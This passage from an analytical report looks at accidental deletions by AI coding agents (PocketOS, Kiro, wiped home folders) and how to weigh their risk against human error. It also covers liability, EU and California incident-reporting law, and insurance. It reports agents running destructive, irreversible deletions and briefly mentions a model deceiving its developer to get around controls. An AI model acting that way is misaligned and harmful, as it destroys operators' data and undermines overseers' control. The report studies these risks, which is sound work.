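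The result also depends on how one counts exposure. Suppose an administrator does 1,000 risky operations a year and wrongly deletes something in 1 of 50,000. An agent does so in only 1 of 100,000, but it does 50,000 operations a year. The agent is twice as safe per operation, yet the firm's chance of at least one accident rises from 2% to 39% a year. If the firm would otherwise have hired 50 administrators for that work, the chance would have been 63%, so the agent is an improvement. If most of the operations happen only because the agent makes them cheap, the firm has taken on new risk and should ask what it gets in return.

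When an agent is compared with an employee, their permissions need to match too. Companies usually give production access to experienced staff, and a new employee may wait months for it. An agent often gets its user's full access on the first day. Kiro, for example, had its engineer's access. If the firm would never have given that access to a newcomer whose habits it didn't know, comparing the agent with a careful senior engineer may understate the risk.

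People's slowness helps more before a destructive command runs than after. An engineer who has to look up a command or find a password has time to reconsider, while an agent can go from an error message to a deletion in seconds. Speed matters less once the command is running. GitLab's engineer reacted almost at once and still lost 300 GB.

The people and the agent should also have the same backups. Otherwise, good backups will make one firm's agent look safe, and failed backups, like GitLab's in 2017, will make another firm's staff look dangerous. Even with equal failure rates, permissions and backups, people's mistakes are less likely to occur at thousands of firms at once, because the firms employ different engineers but may use the same agent.

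### Who is responsible

The case for holding the operator, the person or firm that uses the agent, responsible begins with access. An agent can't delete a database that its operator's credentials don't reach. Only the operator knows what the data is worth and can decide whether to pay for separate backups. A Tom's Hardware reader took this view after the PocketOS deletion, writing, "You are responsible for your system."

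Amazon made the same argument when it blamed the Kiro incident on "user error". The argument is sound but incomplete. Amazon employed the engineers, built Kiro and ran the cloud service it disrupted, so it was responsible whichever of them failed. It also sells Kiro to other companies, which gave it a commercial reason not to blame the product. Engadget reported that Amazon's management had set a goal for 80% of employees to use the tool weekly. Engineers are harder to blame for relying on a tool that their employer is promoting.

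Operators usually can't shift the blame when their customers are harmed. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The ruling concerned what a company owes its customer and left open whether the company could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

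A firm that runs 1,000 tasks will almost never see a failure that occurs once in a million, but the model's developer can see it across all its users and train the next model to avoid it. Developers are therefore most clearly responsible for errors that recur in many different setups, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion over home folders. They are less clearly responsible when the model acts on an incorrect setting, as with Bruno Lemos's test database, because they can't know what each customer's settings point to.

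The tool maker writes the program that turns the model's text into actions. It decides whether a deletion runs at once or waits for approval, and whether the sandbox is on by default. Many people never change the defaults, so the tool maker is in effect choosing for them. It can also be at fault if a safety setting doesn't work, like the Cursor mode that was supposed to prevent changes. Its best defense is that many users turn protections off, but a company that sells a tool for unattended work should expect them to.

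A single safeguard at an infrastructure provider can protect customers from mistakes by any model, tool or tired engineer. Railway extended its waiting period for deletions within about a week of the PocketOS accident, so the fix was evidently not very hard. PocketOS founder Jer Crane accused the companies of "systemic failures" and blamed Railway's design more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Crane also pointed out that Railway was encouraging customers to use coding agents. In Railway's defense, it had documented that these deletions were permanent, and PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file.

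The accident needed several failures at once, so it is fair to call it "systemic", but that word can let everyone, including PocketOS, avoid blame. It seems more useful to hold each party responsible for what it controls: the operator for credentials and backups, the developer for the model's behavior, the tool maker for defaults, and the provider for a way to undo deletions. However, software contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes, sometimes to the fees the customer has paid, so the operator may bear most of the loss regardless of who was at fault.

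### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, says the aim of reporting is to detect risks early and ensure accountability. The provider reports to a national authority, and an investigation and corrective measures can follow, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

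As of December 2026, this duty has little practical effect. Article 73, which creates it, began to apply on 2 August 2026 as originally scheduled, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

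Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, it will send its reports to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

General-purpose coding agents aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so the PocketOS deletion would not have to be reported under Article 73 even after 2027. Separately, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. The deleted home folders come closest to counting as a serious incident because one model's error affected several people, but it is debatable whether losing personal files is "serious harm to property".

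California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a much higher threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to CalMatters (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
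- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property includes intangible property such as data. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight. If an agent accidentally wiped $2 billion worth of records while following instructions, the incident might not qualify.

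None of the reported deletions comes near these thresholds. A faulty router cost Knight Capital $460 million, and an AI agent that caused the same loss would still fall below half the required amount. A patient's death after bad medical advice would probably not count either, unless a court regarded the error as a loss of control. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes models trained with fewer, however widely people use them.

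These limits were deliberate, since SB 53 is about catastrophes. But its author, state senator Scott Wiener, has called its narrowness a mistake after it failed to cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI also wants the state to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). New York and Illinois have passed their own incident-reporting laws for the most advanced models (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

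If the thresholds were lowered, an agency that received a report of every deleted folder could miss the important ones. Aviation offers a partial answer, because pilots can confidentially report near misses to NASA, which looks for patterns and doesn't punish anyone. A similar system for AI agents could collect reports of the small accidents that current laws ignore. Companies would still need to disclose how many tasks their agents perform, since reports alone don't give a failure rate.

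### What insurers will cover

An owner who can't recover a loss from a supplier often can't recover it through ordinary business liability insurance either, because standard American policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, also introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

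The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could affect a firm whose software merely contains an AI feature. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

Insurers worry most about a single cause that produces many claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms that each risk losing $1 million, a yearly premium of $100 per firm would cover the average loss. But if all the firms' agents failed together, the insurer would owe $10 billion after collecting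 $1 million that year.

An insurer can cap its total payout for one AI model or limit how many of one developer's customers it covers. Both protect the insurer, but a cap may leave customers short if they all need to claim in the same year. Insurers also lack the long records they use to price fire or car insurance, and each new model makes the existing records less relevant.

Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. An insurer can price that kind of decline because it can test the tool beforehand. But an agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks is still 99.999% accurate, so an owner who fears that accident needs a policy that covers the single loss.
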